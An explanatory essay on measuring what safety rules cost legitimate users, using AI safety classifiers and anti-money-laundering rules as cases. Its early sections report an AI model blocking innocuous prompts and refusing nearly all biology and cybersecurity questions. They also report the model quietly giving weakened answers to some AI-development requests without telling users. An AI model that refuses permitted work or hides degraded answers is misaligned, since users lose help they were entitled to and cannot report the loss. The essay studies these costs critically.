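# Measuring the burden safety compliance places on legitimate users of AI

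## What the burden is and how it can be measured

Rules and safeguards against misuse usually cover far more people than they aim at. A bank checks all its customers to find the few who launder money, and an AI developer filters every request to stop the rare user who wants help with a weapon. The burden of safety compliance is what legitimate users lose because of such measures. Legitimate users are people and firms with a lawful, harmless purpose who fall under a rule or safeguard aimed at others. Part of the burden is compliance cost, the money and time a firm or person spends to obey a rule, and governments have standard ways of estimating it. The burden also includes losses that don't appear in anyone's accounts, such as a refused request or a product that nobody built.

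On June 9, 2026, Mike Famulare, a principal research scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, filed a bug report about Claude Fable 5, a new model from the AI company Anthropic. In one session he had typed only "hello!" A safety classifier, a smaller automated system that screens requests and answers for dangerous content, blocked the message. Anthropic's software then passed it to a less capable model, a step known as a fallback. Claburn (2026) reported in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* that this happened at the start of essentially every session on Famulare's account. According to Hyrax (2026), a company blog, Famulare concluded that the classifier was reacting to background text that his programming tool sent with each message. That text included the names of health databases he had connected, one of them on the global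 burden of disease.

Anthropic's own figure was that its safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. Both accounts can be true.

### Five kinds of burden

Direct spending is the easiest kind of burden to see. The European Commission's *‘Better regulation’ toolbox 2025* (2025), a manual for officials who estimate the effects of EU laws, divides it into administrative costs, adjustment costs, and charges such as license fees. If an air quality law requires a factory to keep a register of its emissions and hold them below a limit, the register is an administrative cost and the new filters needed to meet the limit are an adjustment cost. AI safeguards can also add small charges to users' bills. Anthropic charges for some refusals that arrive before the model writes anything, including those in its biology category, to discourage people from probing the safeguards at scale.

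Delay is a separate loss. An exporter waits for a license, or a biologist waits for vetted access, where a developer opens a restricted model only to applicants whose identity and purpose it has checked. The European Commission classes unnecessary waiting as a "hassle cost", a category it leaves out of most assessments because nobody has defined it well. This is a serious gap because the wait could easily cost a small firm short of cash more than the paperwork does.

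Another burden is refused or degraded service. Banks sometimes drop whole groups of customers instead of judging each one's risk, a practice called de-risking. Over-refusal is when an AI model declines a request it could safely have answered. Degraded service is harder to count than refusal because the user still gets a response. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 at launch gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about developing advanced AI models, without telling users. Anthropic soon promised to make that safeguard visible, but while it was hidden, users had no way to report the loss.

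A supplier may also leave a market, in which case its customers lose the product and the remaining suppliers face less competition. Exit can distort surveys of compliance costs, because firms that have closed no longer answer them. Average reported spending can therefore fall just when a rule has done the most damage.

The last kind consists of products and questions that never appear. A founder decides against starting a company, or a researcher learns which subjects the model blocks and stops raising them. The Commission lists lost investment and innovation among the indirect costs of regulation, but official totals often exclude indirect costs. According to the Regulatory Policy Committee's guidance, *Direct versus indirect impacts* (2019), the British government uses a measure's net direct cost to business to decide whether it is too minor for full scrutiny. A rule that costs businesses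 little to obey but keeps many products off the market could therefore avoid full scrutiny.

### Intended and collateral cost

When an export ban stops a chip maker from selling to a barred buyer, the lost sale is an intended cost, and the rule has worked. If the chip maker also turns away a lawful buyer because checking would take weeks and a mistake would bring a fine, it is over-complying, or doing more than the rule requires, and that lost sale is a collateral cost. A collateral cost is any loss that a rule or safeguard causes to legitimate users, including refusals, delays and products never made. Both lost sales look the same in the chip maker's accounts, so the total revenue lost to export controls cannot be used to measure collateral cost until someone separates the two.

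A burden on legitimate users is collateral if it isn't the purpose of the rule, even if the developer foresaw it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. Some of the blocked queries were part of a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that a developer blocks on purpose so that fewer dangerous ones get through. The burden was still collateral, because nobody built the safeguard to stop people from asking about their lab results.

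Economists face the related problem of deciding whose losses count. Zerbe, in *The concept of standing in benefit-cost analysis*, borrows the legal term "standing" for it and asks, among other things, whether an analysis should count foreigners' preferences. This matters a great deal for export controls, since many of the lawful buyers who lose out live abroad. An older dispute is whether a criminal's gains should be counted, as much of the economics of crime has done. An analysis of the burden on legitimate users can mostly ignore that dispute.

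Some of the business a company loses is transferred to its competitors. If a bank turns away a lawful customer who then opens an account at another bank, the first bank loses business and the second gains it. Those changes roughly cancel for society, so the net burden is the customer's lost time plus any difference in price or quality between the two accounts.

### Methods of measurement

The most direct method is to ask firms what they spend, or to work it out from their accounts. The Commission's standard formula for administrative cost multiplies the hourly cost of labor by the hours a task takes, the number of firms, and how often each firm performs the task. For fees, if 2,500 firms each pay a €500 license fee twice a year, the annual cost is €2.5 million. The analyst then subtracts what firms would have spent anyway, since most businesses would keep accounts even if the law didn't require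 it. Estimating that amount takes judgment, and firms that dislike a rule have a reason to understate it. The Commission also warns that self-reported figures are prone to bias and that many firms never reply.

Economists can estimate compliance costs by looking at jobs instead of asking about particular rules. The OECD working paper *Regulatory compliance costs and productivity* rates how much regulatory work each occupation involves and adds up the wages paid for that work, which came to 4.2% of US wages in 2024, up from 4.0% in 2012. This figure covers all regulation, not only safety rules. Like any measure of spending, it also leaves out the customers whom firms turned away.

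Evaluators can send an AI model prepared requests and count the refusals. The simplest score, the reject rate in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, is the number of refused queries divided by the number of all queries, harmful and harmless. TAIRC objects in *Measuring Refusal Quality Without Rewarding Blanket Refusals* that a model could get a perfect score on such a test by refusing everything. A usable test needs both harmful and harmless requests and reports the refusal rate for each separately. Evaluators must also decide how to score requests that fall back to a weaker model. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Vals AI published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one that accepted the weaker model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

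Because the evaluator picks the test requests, the resulting rate is evidence about those requests and may be far from what ordinary users encounter, whatever scoring rule is used. The rate also depends on the setting. If Famulare's diagnosis was right, a tester who typed "hello!" with no health databases attached would probably have received a normal reply.

Production logs record live use, so they avoid the problem of the artificial mix. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a scheme in which each refusal reaches the customer's software with a machine-readable flag and, in many cases, a category such as cybersecurity. A developer or a large customer can therefore count refusals by day and by subject. However, a question about a toxin can look the same in the logs whether a pharmacologist or a poisoner typed it, so someone has to review a sample and guess the intent. The counts are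 also an imperfect measure of burden, because a user who rewords a question four times adds four refusals and a user who has given up on the product adds none. Outsiders seldom have access to the logs.

Share prices offer a quick estimate of what investors expect a rule to cost. In an event study, the economist takes a company's return on the day of the announcement, subtracts the return predicted from the stock's usual relation to the market, and multiplies the difference by the company's value. Suppose a company worth $100 billion falls 3% on a day when the market's movement predicted a fall of 1%. The estimated loss is 2%, or $2 billion. The method works only if the announcement is a surprise and no other news about the company comes out that day. It also measures only the effect on shareholders of listed firms, which leaves out customers' losses. A large firm's shares may even rise if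 investors think the rule will drive its smaller rivals out of business.

Difference-in-differences estimates a rule's effect by comparing the change among cases it covers with the change among similar cases it does not. If launches of new apps fall from 1,000 a month to 700 where a law applies, and from 1,000 to 900 elsewhere, the estimated effect is (700 − 1,000) − (900 − 1,000) = −200 apps a month. Because the method uses counts of what reached the market, it can detect exits and missing products that a survey would not find. It assumes, often doubtfully, that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the law. The Commission points out that the groups may have differed from the start, and that many laws cover everyone at once. When a law covers everyone, the best available comparison is between firms more and less exposed to it. The law can also affect the comparison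 group. If some developers moved their launches out of the covered region, the estimate of 200 overstates the worldwide loss.

Structural models can estimate the most, but they also rest on the most assumptions. The economist writes down equations for how firms decide to enter a market and how customers choose among products, fits the equations to real data, and simulates the same market without the rule. The estimated cost of the rule is the difference between the two markets in profits and in benefit to customers. This method can put a money value on products that nobody made, but the modeler has to infer how much customers would have liked them from the products that did exist. If the missing products would mostly have been of little value, or if one of them would have been as important as the web browser, the estimate will be badly wrong, and later data may never reveal the error.

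### False positives and base rates

A false positive is a harmless request, customer or transaction that a safeguard treats as dangerous. The false-positive rate is the share of all harmless cases that the safeguard flags or blocks. The base rate is the share of all cases that are dangerous. When the base rate is tiny, most of the people that even a good classifier blocks will be innocent.

A hypothetical AI service handles 100 million sessions a month. One in a million is malicious, which makes 100 malicious sessions and 99,999,900 harmless ones. The service's classifier catches 95% of the malicious sessions, so it blocks 95 and misses 5.

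| False-positive rate | Harmless sessions blocked | Malicious sessions blocked | Malicious share of blocked sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 5 million | 95 | one in roughly 53,000 |
| 0.05% | about 50,000 | 95 | one in about 530 |

In general, if *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of malicious cases caught and *f* the false-positive rate, the number of harmless sessions blocked for each malicious one is *f*(1 − *b*) / (*s* × *b*). Catching all 100 malicious sessions instead of 95 would make little difference. At a 5% false-positive rate, one blocked session in 50,000 would be malicious. If malicious users were ten times as common and the catch rate were 95%, the figure would be about one in 5,300. The false-positive rate matters most for legitimate users, and it is also the quantity a developer can change. The table is optimistic in holding the catch rate at 95% in both rows. That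 requires a better classifier, because loosening the old one would normally let more malicious sessions through.

The ratio cannot show whether the blocking is worthwhile. One in 53,000 might be acceptable if each malicious session threatened an epidemic, but might not be if the blocked wrongdoers got the same help elsewhere. Break-even analysis addresses this question by working out how much harm a measure must prevent to justify its burden. Real base rates are also much less certain than the invented one, because developers cannot count the malicious sessions they fail to notice.

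The false-positive rate also depends on who decides what counts as harmless. Anthropic uses "false positive" to mean that the classifier fired on content outside its intended scope, and that scope includes virology, toxicology and molecular design. These fields are dual-use, meaning they have both harmless and harmful uses. Blocking a vaccine researcher's virology question therefore counts as correct in the developer's figures, even though it would be a false positive if judged by the researcher's purpose. So a developer could bring its reported false-positive rate close to zero without making the model any more useful to a virologist.

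### Which denominator

Anthropic's figure of under 5% was a share of sessions, and a session can contain one request or hundreds. Suppose a classifier blocks one harmless request in 1,000, at random. A session of 50 requests then has about a 5% chance of containing at least one block, because 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05. A user who has 20 such sessions in a month makes 1,000 requests and has about a 63% chance of being blocked at least once. The developer could truthfully publish 0.1%, 5% or 63% for the same classifier, depending on whether it counted requests, sessions or monthly users.

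In practice, blocks depend on the subject matter rather than occurring at random. An average of 5% of sessions triggering the classifier could mean that nearly every user is blocked occasionally, or that one user in twenty is blocked in every session and the rest never are. Famulare's account was close to the second pattern, and the company-wide figure did not show that such accounts existed.

The measured burden can vary widely with the choice of tasks, as several results for Fable 5 collected in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* show. The model fell back on about 8% of the tasks in one general index and refused about 35% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks with checkable outcomes. Vals AI found that it refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. These figures are compatible because they cover different tasks, but only the last would have been much use to a working biologist.

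The same arithmetic applies to organizations. Claburn quoted Anthropic's estimate that the hidden safeguard on AI development would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If all the affected traffic came from those organizations, and they sent no more than an average amount each, the safeguard would affect at least 30% of their traffic. They were probably heavier users than average, which would lower the share, but it would still be far above 0.03%.

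The OECD catalogue advises breaking reject rates down by subgroup and type of input. Evaluators have to seek out members of small subgroups deliberately. If one user in 10,000 is an epidemiologist, a random sample of 10,000 users will contain about one, which is too few to show how a safeguard treats epidemiologists.

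## What money-laundering rules cost and what they catch

Money laundering means disguising the criminal origin of money so that its owner can spend it openly. The United Nations estimates that $800 billion to $2 trillion is laundered each year, according to The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026). Governments rely on banks to spot it. Auditors and economists were studying the rules for banks long before AI safeguards existed, and some of their cost data come from inside the banks. They know much less about how much crime the rules prevent than about what the rules cost.

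### What a bank has to do

The main American law against money laundering is the Bank Secrecy Act. For *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for the US Congress, studied how 11 banks and credit unions comply with the act. Compliance starts when a customer opens an account. The bank collects the customer's name, address, date of birth, tax number and occupation, and asks how the account will be used. A company also has to name its owners. A second employee checks the file for gaps and warning signs, and the bank gives the account a risk rating, which determines how closely it will monitor the account. Collecting and reviewing the information took about 30 minutes for a personal account and over an hour for a business one. The average cost was $15 per new account.

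The bank then monitors transactions. At small banks, employees watch for odd behavior and read daily lists of transactions. Larger banks use software that raises an alert when a transaction breaks a preset rule or departs from the customer's usual pattern. An employee reviews each alert and either closes it or opens an investigation. If a transaction of $5,000 or more still looks suspicious, the bank files a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury that shares the reports with police and prosecutors. The bank must also report cash transactions above $10,000, whether or not they look suspicious.

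One community bank in GAO's sample reviewed about 7,000 alerts in 2018, investigated 60 of them and filed nine reports. More than 99% of the alerts led to no report, and the nine reports were of suspicions rather than proven crimes. GAO estimated that the bank spent about $4,100 on each report. That is roughly $37,000 in all, or about $5 per alert, excluding software.

Most of these false positives probably did not affect the customer, because the bank closed the alert and the customer never heard about it. A bank's mistake mainly hurts the customer when the bank holds up a payment or closes the account. By contrast, when an AI safety classifier wrongly blocks a request, the user loses the answer immediately.

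The cost of a report ranged from about $300 to $18,000 across the 11 banks. At the bank with the lowest cost, most reports concerned customers who split up cash deposits to stay below the $10,000 limit, and each report took less than two hours. The bank with the highest cost filed only two reports, both about possible fraud involving older customers, and spent about 80 hours on each. Cost per report is a poor measure of efficiency because the expensive reports may well have been more useful.

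### Estimates of the total bill

The largest estimates of compliance spending come from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance technology. *The True Cost of Anti-Money Laundering Compliance* (2017), its report, recommends the kind of technology it sells. For the report, a market research firm telephoned 250 managers in France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Switzerland and asked what their firms spent. LexisNexis scaled the answers up to every financial institution in the five countries and estimated a total of US$83.5 billion a year, including $46.4 billion in Germany. The interviewers did not tell respondents that LexisNexis was paying for the survey, which reduces one kind of bias. But managers could still overestimate their own costs, and about 50 firms per country is a small sample for a national total.

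A widely used worldwide figure of $200 billion to $400 billion a year appears to have the same sponsor. In *No Country for Dirty Money?*, Fracassi, Lee and Roukny attribute it to a 2023 Forrester Consulting study, and their reference links to LexisNexis Risk Solutions' website.

GAO's study was publicly funded and requested by a member of Congress. The auditors estimated the cost of each duty by adding up staff time, software and contractors' bills. Totals for 2018 ranged from about $14,000 at a small credit union to about $21 million at one of the two largest banks. Compliance made up about 2% of operating expenses at the three smallest institutions and about 0.6% at the three largest. These figures exclude fines and indirect costs such as office space. GAO picked the 11 institutions for their variety, so the results can't be used to estimate a national total.

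The vendor's estimates are far higher where the figures can be compared. European managers told LexisNexis that checking a new domestic retail customer took about seven hours on average, compared with GAO's figure of 30 minutes for a personal account. Some managers may have included time spent waiting for documents. The gap is wider in the Dutch figures. *The Effectiveness of Anti-Money Laundering Policy* (Ferwerda, 2018) uses an earlier estimate that Dutch firms spent €40.1 million on their identification and reporting duties in 2007. LexisNexis put the Dutch total at $2.0 billion ten years later, roughly 40 times as much. The rules had become stricter by then, and LexisNexis counted more activities, including sanctions screening, but these differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

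GAO also summarized a 2016 study by the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank. Heritage took the government's estimates of the hours each requirement takes, priced them at $62 an hour, and added training and implementation. The total for US financial institutions was between $4.7 billion and $7.9 billion a year, less than a tenth of the LexisNexis total for five countries whose combined economy is about half as large as America's. GAO warns that such studies cover different institutions and count different things, and official estimates of hours may be too low. Still, actual spending is probably well below the vendor's totals.

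Small institutions spend proportionally more on compliance partly because they cannot spread the cost of software over many customers. FinCEN sent banks 28 lists of suspects in 2018 and required them to search their records for each name. One small credit union did this by hand, which took about eight hours per list and made up about a third of its compliance costs. The other ten institutions used software and mostly finished a list within an hour.

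Legitimate customers bear some of the burden as well. Ten of GAO's 11 institutions charged no special fee for compliance, but some said they set interest rates and account fees to cover general overhead. The firms LexisNexis surveyed estimated that they lost 3.5% of prospective customers through refusals and walkouts, and that compliance checks delayed almost 9% of account openings. Many of the lost customers presumably opened accounts elsewhere. GAO's totals also omit the business that banks avoided to keep compliance costs down, such as accounts for money-transfer companies.

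### Why banks may report too much

US authorities fine banks for failing to report money laundering but not for reporting innocent customers. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) presents a mathematical model of how banks behave under such rules. In the model, a bank monitors a transaction and sees a high (suspicious) or low signal, which is usually right but never certain. The bank can file a report but cannot convey how suspicious the transaction is, so the government knows only whether a report exists.

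A bank that doesn't report a transaction risks a fine. The expected fine is the probability that the transaction is laundering, times the chance that the government discovers it anyway, times the size of the fine. The bank reports whenever the expected fine exceeds the cost of reporting.

Suppose a bank handles 10,000 transactions, of which 100 are laundering, and its signal is right 90% of the time for both kinds. The signal will be high for 90 of the laundering transactions and for 990 of the 9,900 legitimate ones, so about one high-signal transaction in 12 is laundering. Among the 8,920 low-signal transactions there are only ten cases of laundering, or one in 892. Suppose also that a report costs the bank $50 and that the government discovers 10% of unreported laundering. The bank's behavior then depends on the fine:

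| Fine for a missed case | Expected fine if silent, high signal | Expected fine if silent, low signal | Transactions reported | Laundering among reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $42 | $0.56 | none | none |
| $20,000 | $167 | $2.24 | 1,080 | 1 in 12 |
| $1 million | $8,333 | $112 | 10,000 | 1 in 100 |

With the $1 million fine, the bank reports everything. The police then have all 100 laundering transactions in their files, but the reports don't help them pick those out. If they have time to investigate 500 reports chosen at random, they will find about 42 cases when the fine is $20,000 and about five when it is $1 million. The higher fine also raises the bank's spending on reports from $54,000 to $500,000.

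Takáts's main remedy is to lower the fines. Another is to charge banks a fee for each report, so that false positives cost them money too. In the example, a $100 fee would raise the cost of a report to $150. Even with the $1 million fine, the bank would then report only high-signal transactions, because failing to report a low-signal one costs it just $112 on average. Takáts also concludes that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. The government will investigate serious laundering harder and is more likely to discover a missed case, so a smaller fine gives the bank the same incentive to report.

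The evidence for the model is mixed. Takáts points out that US fines rose over the preceding decade, especially after the Patriot Act of 2001, and that banks filed more reports while prosecutions for laundering fell. The model predicts this pattern, but prosecutors may also have had other priorities after the September 11 attacks. *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009) found that reporting had increased in most countries while the quality of the information declined, with the Netherlands as an exception.

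Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) ran a stronger test in Italy. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* used difference-in-differences to compare inspected banks with similar uninspected banks. Inspections led banks to file more reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. This is compatible with Takáts's model, because the Italian banks may have been reporting too little before the inspections. In the table, raising the fine from $5,000 to $20,000 makes the reports useful, and only the much larger increase makes them useless. The model gives a reason to think that pressure on banks can be too high, but a government can't determine from it whether its own pressure is too high.

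American reports also contain more information than those in the model. A suspicious activity report includes a written account of what the bank saw, and the FBI searches all of the reports electronically. GAO surveyed investigators, analysts and prosecutors at six federal agencies and estimated that more than 72% had used bank reports in their work between 2015 and 2018. About 74% of those users said they had no other source for the information, or none as efficient. A large number of irrelevant reports does little harm when an investigator already has a suspect's name, but it matters more when the police are looking through the reports for new suspects.

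AI developers can face a similar imbalance. A developer that expects a scandal over one dangerous answer but no penalty for refusing thousands of harmless requests has a reason to over-refuse. Users, rather than the police, then bear the main loss.

By June 2026 the US Treasury was preparing to overhaul the American rules, The Regulatory Review reported. The EU adopted a single rulebook in 2024, and most of it was due to apply from July 2027. Some US industry associations support raising the dollar thresholds for reporting. According to GAO, doubling them would have reduced cash reports by 65% and suspicious activity reports by 21% in 2018. The savings would probably have been small. Cash reporting made up about 3% of direct compliance costs at the 11 institutions, so a 65% cut would have saved about 2%. Suspicious activity reporting made up about 25%, but most of that money went on monitoring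 transactions and investigating alerts, and much of that work would have had to continue. Law enforcement agencies told GAO that they would lose useful information if the thresholds rose.

Better feedback might help banks more, because a bank that knew which reports the police had used could stop filing the useless kinds. But US law enforcement agencies largely do not collect data on their use of the reports or the reports' effect on cases, according to a GAO finding reported by ABA Banking Journal. FinCEN therefore cannot tell banks much about which reports were worth filing.

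### What happens when a country tightens its rules

Countries with stricter money-laundering rules trade more with each other, but this may be because rich countries tend to have both strict rules and a lot of trade. To measure the effect of the rules themselves, Fracassi and colleagues used the inspection schedule of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the international body that sets the standards.

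FATF evaluates each country about once every ten years. It sets the order at the start of each round, mostly by repeating the order of the previous one, so a country's evaluation date has little to do with how its economy is doing. Countries that do badly can end up on a public gray list or blacklist, which makes it harder for them to raise money abroad. Countries therefore improve their rules when FATF is monitoring them. More than 85% of the improvement in compliance came in the three years after an evaluation, and the rest in the roughly seven years before the next one.

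The economists matched each evaluated country with five others of similar income, population and earlier compliance that FATF was not evaluating at the time. They used difference-in-differences to compare the two groups from two years before the evaluation to four years after it, treating the evaluation dates as a natural experiment.

Trade fell by 3.7% in the evaluated countries relative to the others. Most of the fall came in the third and fourth years, when trade was as much as 10% below its earlier level, which fits the timing of the rule changes. Trade held up better with partners that already had stricter standards, because the evaluated country's standards were moving closer to theirs. Trade may even have increased between countries whose standards had started far apart.

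Foreign direct investment, such as building a factory abroad or buying a company there, rose by 8.1%. Fracassi and colleagues suggest that investors value a cleaner financial system and go through the checks only once for a large project, while a trading company has to go through them repeatedly.

Not all of the 3.7% is a collateral cost. The rules are meant to stop criminals from moving money into a country by overstating the value of its exports, and exports did fall more than imports. Some of the lost trade was therefore an intended cost, and some of it existed only on false invoices. The estimate is also an average over pairs of countries that appears to count a small trading relationship as much as a large one, so the loss in dollars could be quite different from 3.7%.

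Detected money-laundering cases rose by 31%. Banks may have become better at spotting laundering, or governments may have brought more cases because FATF was watching. The economists found no measurable change in the crimes that produce the money. They looked at corruption, bribery, fraud and human trafficking, and at drug prices, drug treatment and overdoses.

Fracassi and colleagues give several reasons not to read this as proof that the rules fail:

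- A result that is not statistically significant does not show that the effect is zero.
- Stricter rules may deter some crimes while helping the police to detect others, and the two effects can cancel out in the statistics.
- Crime data are poor enough to hide a change.
- Four years may be too short for new laws to change what criminals do.
- Criminals may move their business to countries with weaker rules.

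The arguments about data and time are convincing. The argument about detection works for fraud and trafficking, where the statistics depend on what the police find, but it hardly applies to drug prices or overdose deaths. The last argument is displacement, where blocked wrongdoers get the same help from another source. This is a good reason to doubt that one country's success reduces crime worldwide, but it does not explain why the economists found no success. If crime had moved from the evaluated countries to the comparison group, the method would have exaggerated the benefit. The lack of any visible effect on drugs is therefore weak evidence against the rules. It also concerns only a further tightening, so it cannot show what would happen if a country abolished its rules.

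### Seized money and deterrence

Some critics think anti-money-laundering rules are almost useless. Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, concludes that the rules affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances and that compliance costs are more than a hundred times the money recovered. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes figures showing that authorities intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds each year, while banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance and pay another $8 billion in penalties. Pol concedes that the data are poor and that the findings "cannot be definitive."

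The spending and recovery figures are both uncertain. Estimates collected by Fracassi and colleagues put the share of criminal money intercepted between 0.1% and 1.1%. At 1.1%, authorities would recover $33 billion, and the ratio of costs to recoveries would fall from 100 to about nine. If the spending figure were also ten times too high, which is conceivable given the Dutch comparison, costs and recoveries would be roughly equal. But on any of these estimates criminals keep about 99% of their money, so Pol is right that seizures alone do them little damage.

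The more serious problem is that seized money does not measure deterrence. Suppose criminals would launder $100 billion without any rules. The rules deter them from laundering $20 billion of it, and the police seize 1% of the remaining $80 billion. The interception rate is 1%, but it could also be 1% if the rules had deterred nobody. Pol (2018), in *Uncomfortable truths?*, called the rate an "interim proxy" for effectiveness, but it can't distinguish between these two cases.

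The price of laundering is a better clue. Takáts cites estimates that professional launderers charge 5% to 15% of the sum they handle. A 10% fee costs a criminal a hundred times as much as a 0.1% risk of seizure would on average. Criminals would have less reason to pay this fee if banks accepted their cash without questions, though they might still pay part of it to hide money from the police, and some launder their own. It is also unclear how much crime a 10% fee prevents, since a profitable drug business could absorb it. If stricter rules raised the fee a lot, drugs might become more expensive, but Fracassi and colleagues found no sign of that.

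A 2020 study of Colombia by Slutzky, Villamizar-Villegas and Williams, summarized by Fracassi and colleagues, provides some direct evidence that money-laundering rules deter criminals. After Colombia increased enforcement, criminals deposited less money in its banks. The banks then lent less to businesses that had nothing to do with crime, so legitimate borrowers bore part of the cost of enforcement.

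Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, call the system complicated and expensive and say it "seems far from effective," though they acknowledge that its effects are hard to measure. The evidence supports their judgment better than Pol's.

Ferwerda tried to set out all the costs and benefits together. No EU country had complete data, so Ferwerda combined statistics from the 27 member states and adjusted them to fit a hypothetical country of 10 million people. The costs came to about €44 million a year. Private firms' duties accounted for €22 million and supervision for €14 million, and the rest went on policy staff, the office that receives the reports, police, courts and prisons. Ferwerda quantified only one benefit, €0.47 million in confiscated money, after reducing the amount to allow for money that the police could have confiscated by prosecuting the original crime.

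That is a ratio of about 93 to one, close to Pol's, but it compares nearly all the public and business spending with the only benefit anyone could count. Ferwerda marks five other benefits as unknown, including less laundering and fewer underlying crimes. There are also no figures for legitimate customers' losses from delayed payments or for everyone's loss of privacy. The spending estimates are rough too. Supervision could cost from €0.3 million to €112 million, and the figure for private firms rests on the single Dutch estimate.

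Ferwerda's total is about €4.40 per person per year, while the LexisNexis figure for Germany is about $560 per person. The rules would have to prevent only a little crime to be worth their cost if Ferwerda's total is nearer the truth, but a great deal if the LexisNexis figure is.

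## Banks that turn away lawful customers

These spending totals exclude the losses of customers whom banks refuse or drop. One such customer was Dahabshiil, a company that Somalis in Britain used to send money to their families. When Barclays, the last large British bank to serve it, decided to close the account, the families stood to lose the payments. *‘De-Risking’, De-Banking and Denials of Bank Services* (de Koker and Casanovas, 2024) places the case in a wave of de-risking that alarmed regulators around the world in 2014. Banks were dropping money-transfer companies as a group, including those that had done nothing wrong.

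### Why a bank drops a whole group

A bank can lose money on a customer who is almost certainly honest. Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016), in *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows*, describe the bank's choice with a simple model. The more a bank spends on checking a customer, the less likely a regulator is to punish it if the customer turns out to be a criminal. The bank picks the amount of checking that makes the cost of the checks plus the expected penalty as small as possible. It then keeps the customer only if the account still makes a profit:

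expected profit = *R* − *m* − *d* − *p*(*d*) × *F*

Here *R* is the revenue from the account, *m* is the ordinary cost of running it, *d* is the spending on extra checks, *p*(*d*) is the chance of a penalty given those checks, and *F* is everything the penalty would cost the bank.

Collin and colleagues cite one British bank's cost estimates for a correspondent account, which a bank holds for another bank to carry that bank's payments abroad. The account usually cost at most £2,400 to maintain, and extra checks could add £7,000 to £20,000. They also cite research which found that a fined firm loses business worth over seven times the fine. On that basis, a £12.5 million fine would cost a bank about £100 million in total.

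Suppose these costs are yearly and *F* is £100 million. The yearly chance of a penalty is one in 10,000 without extra checks, one in 100,000 with £7,000 of checks, and one in a million with £20,000 of checks. These probabilities are invented, and real banks find theirs hard to estimate.

| Bank's choice | Expected penalty | Profit if the account earns £8,000 | Profit if the account earns £50,000 |
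|---|---|---|---|
| No extra checks | £10,000 | −£4,400 | £37,600 |
| £7,000 of checks | £1,000 | −£2,400 | £39,600 |
| £20,000 of checks | £100 | −£14,500 | £27,500 |
| Close the account | £0 | £0 | £0 |

The bank checks the large customer but closes the small customer's account, although the two are equally risky. It has to close any account that earns it less than £10,400, unless the customer agrees to pay more.

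Dropping only the dangerous customers would be fairer, but the bank would have to spend £7,000 checking each customer to identify them. It goes by country and line of business instead, because those cost almost nothing to check. Careful money-transfer companies also lose their accounts when the bank drops the careless ones, because proving that a company is careful would cost more than the bank earns from it.

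With a smaller penalty, the bank would keep the small account. If *F* were £10 million, the expected penalty without extra checks would be £1,000, and the bank would make £4,600 a year. But the bank would also stop doing extra checks on the large customer, since they would cost more than they saved. If regulators cut fines until every lawful customer had an account, they would also lose some of the checks that the fines encourage.

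### Doing more than the law asks

FATF's standards require a bank to end a relationship if it cannot manage the customer's risk, but not if the risk is manageable and merely expensive to check. A bank that drops such a customer anyway is over-complying, and the profit calculation only partly explains why.

De Koker and Casanovas draw on a 2011 South African study of why many banks kept stricter identity checks than the law required. For a basic account aimed at people on low incomes, banks could use simpler checks, which should have saved them money. Researchers interviewed the banks' compliance officers, discussed the results with them and other stakeholders at two workshops, and identified 14 reasons for the banks' caution.

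Several of the reasons involved fear. When a regulation was unclear, officers designed procedures to satisfy every interpretation a court might adopt. They worried about penalties for the bank and their own careers, and some thought the regulator would not tolerate honest mistakes. Others hoped caution would earn them leniency later. Foreign-owned banks often followed the stricter rules of the owner's country.

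Banks also kept strict checks for reasons that had little to do with punishment. Changing the enrollment forms meant changing computer systems, which could take years. Some banks found one strict procedure easier to manage than several, or did not trust counter staff to use their judgment. Simpler checks would also have given banks less information to use in selling customers other products. Lower fines would not address these reasons, though a regulator could help with some of them by writing clearer rules and changing the rules less often.

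The interviews can't show how much each reason mattered, and they were about identity checks rather than closed accounts. They also took place when regulators still prescribed the checks in detail. Since 2012 FATF has required banks to assess risks themselves and adjust their checks to match. De Koker and Casanovas argue that the same reasons still apply, which seems right, because cautious officers now have more decisions to make. They add that risk assessors often treat a suspect $100 transfer as having consequences as severe as a $100,000 one. This makes customers who transfer small amounts look riskier than they are.

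Fines also grew much larger. In 2012 the British bank HSBC agreed to pay US authorities a then-record $1.92 billion for letting Mexican drug money through. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay about $8.9 billion for dealing with countries and organizations under US sanctions. Later that year FATF warned banks against "the wholesale cutting loose of entire classes of customer". De Koker and Casanovas think the warning had little effect because the fines continued and supervisors seldom asked banks to justify a refusal. A bank therefore risked far less by dropping a good customer than by keeping a bad one.

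### Lost correspondents and lost exports

Banks also stop serving other banks. Most pairs of banks in different countries have no accounts with each other, so an exporter's local bank relies on a correspondent bank to bring in payment from abroad. Correspondents also issue letters of credit, which assure an exporter of payment if the goods are shipped as agreed. Between January 2011 and December 2017, the number of active correspondents fell by 9.3% in Northern America, 27.6% in the rest of the Americas, and between 15.5% and 19% in other regions, according to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system.

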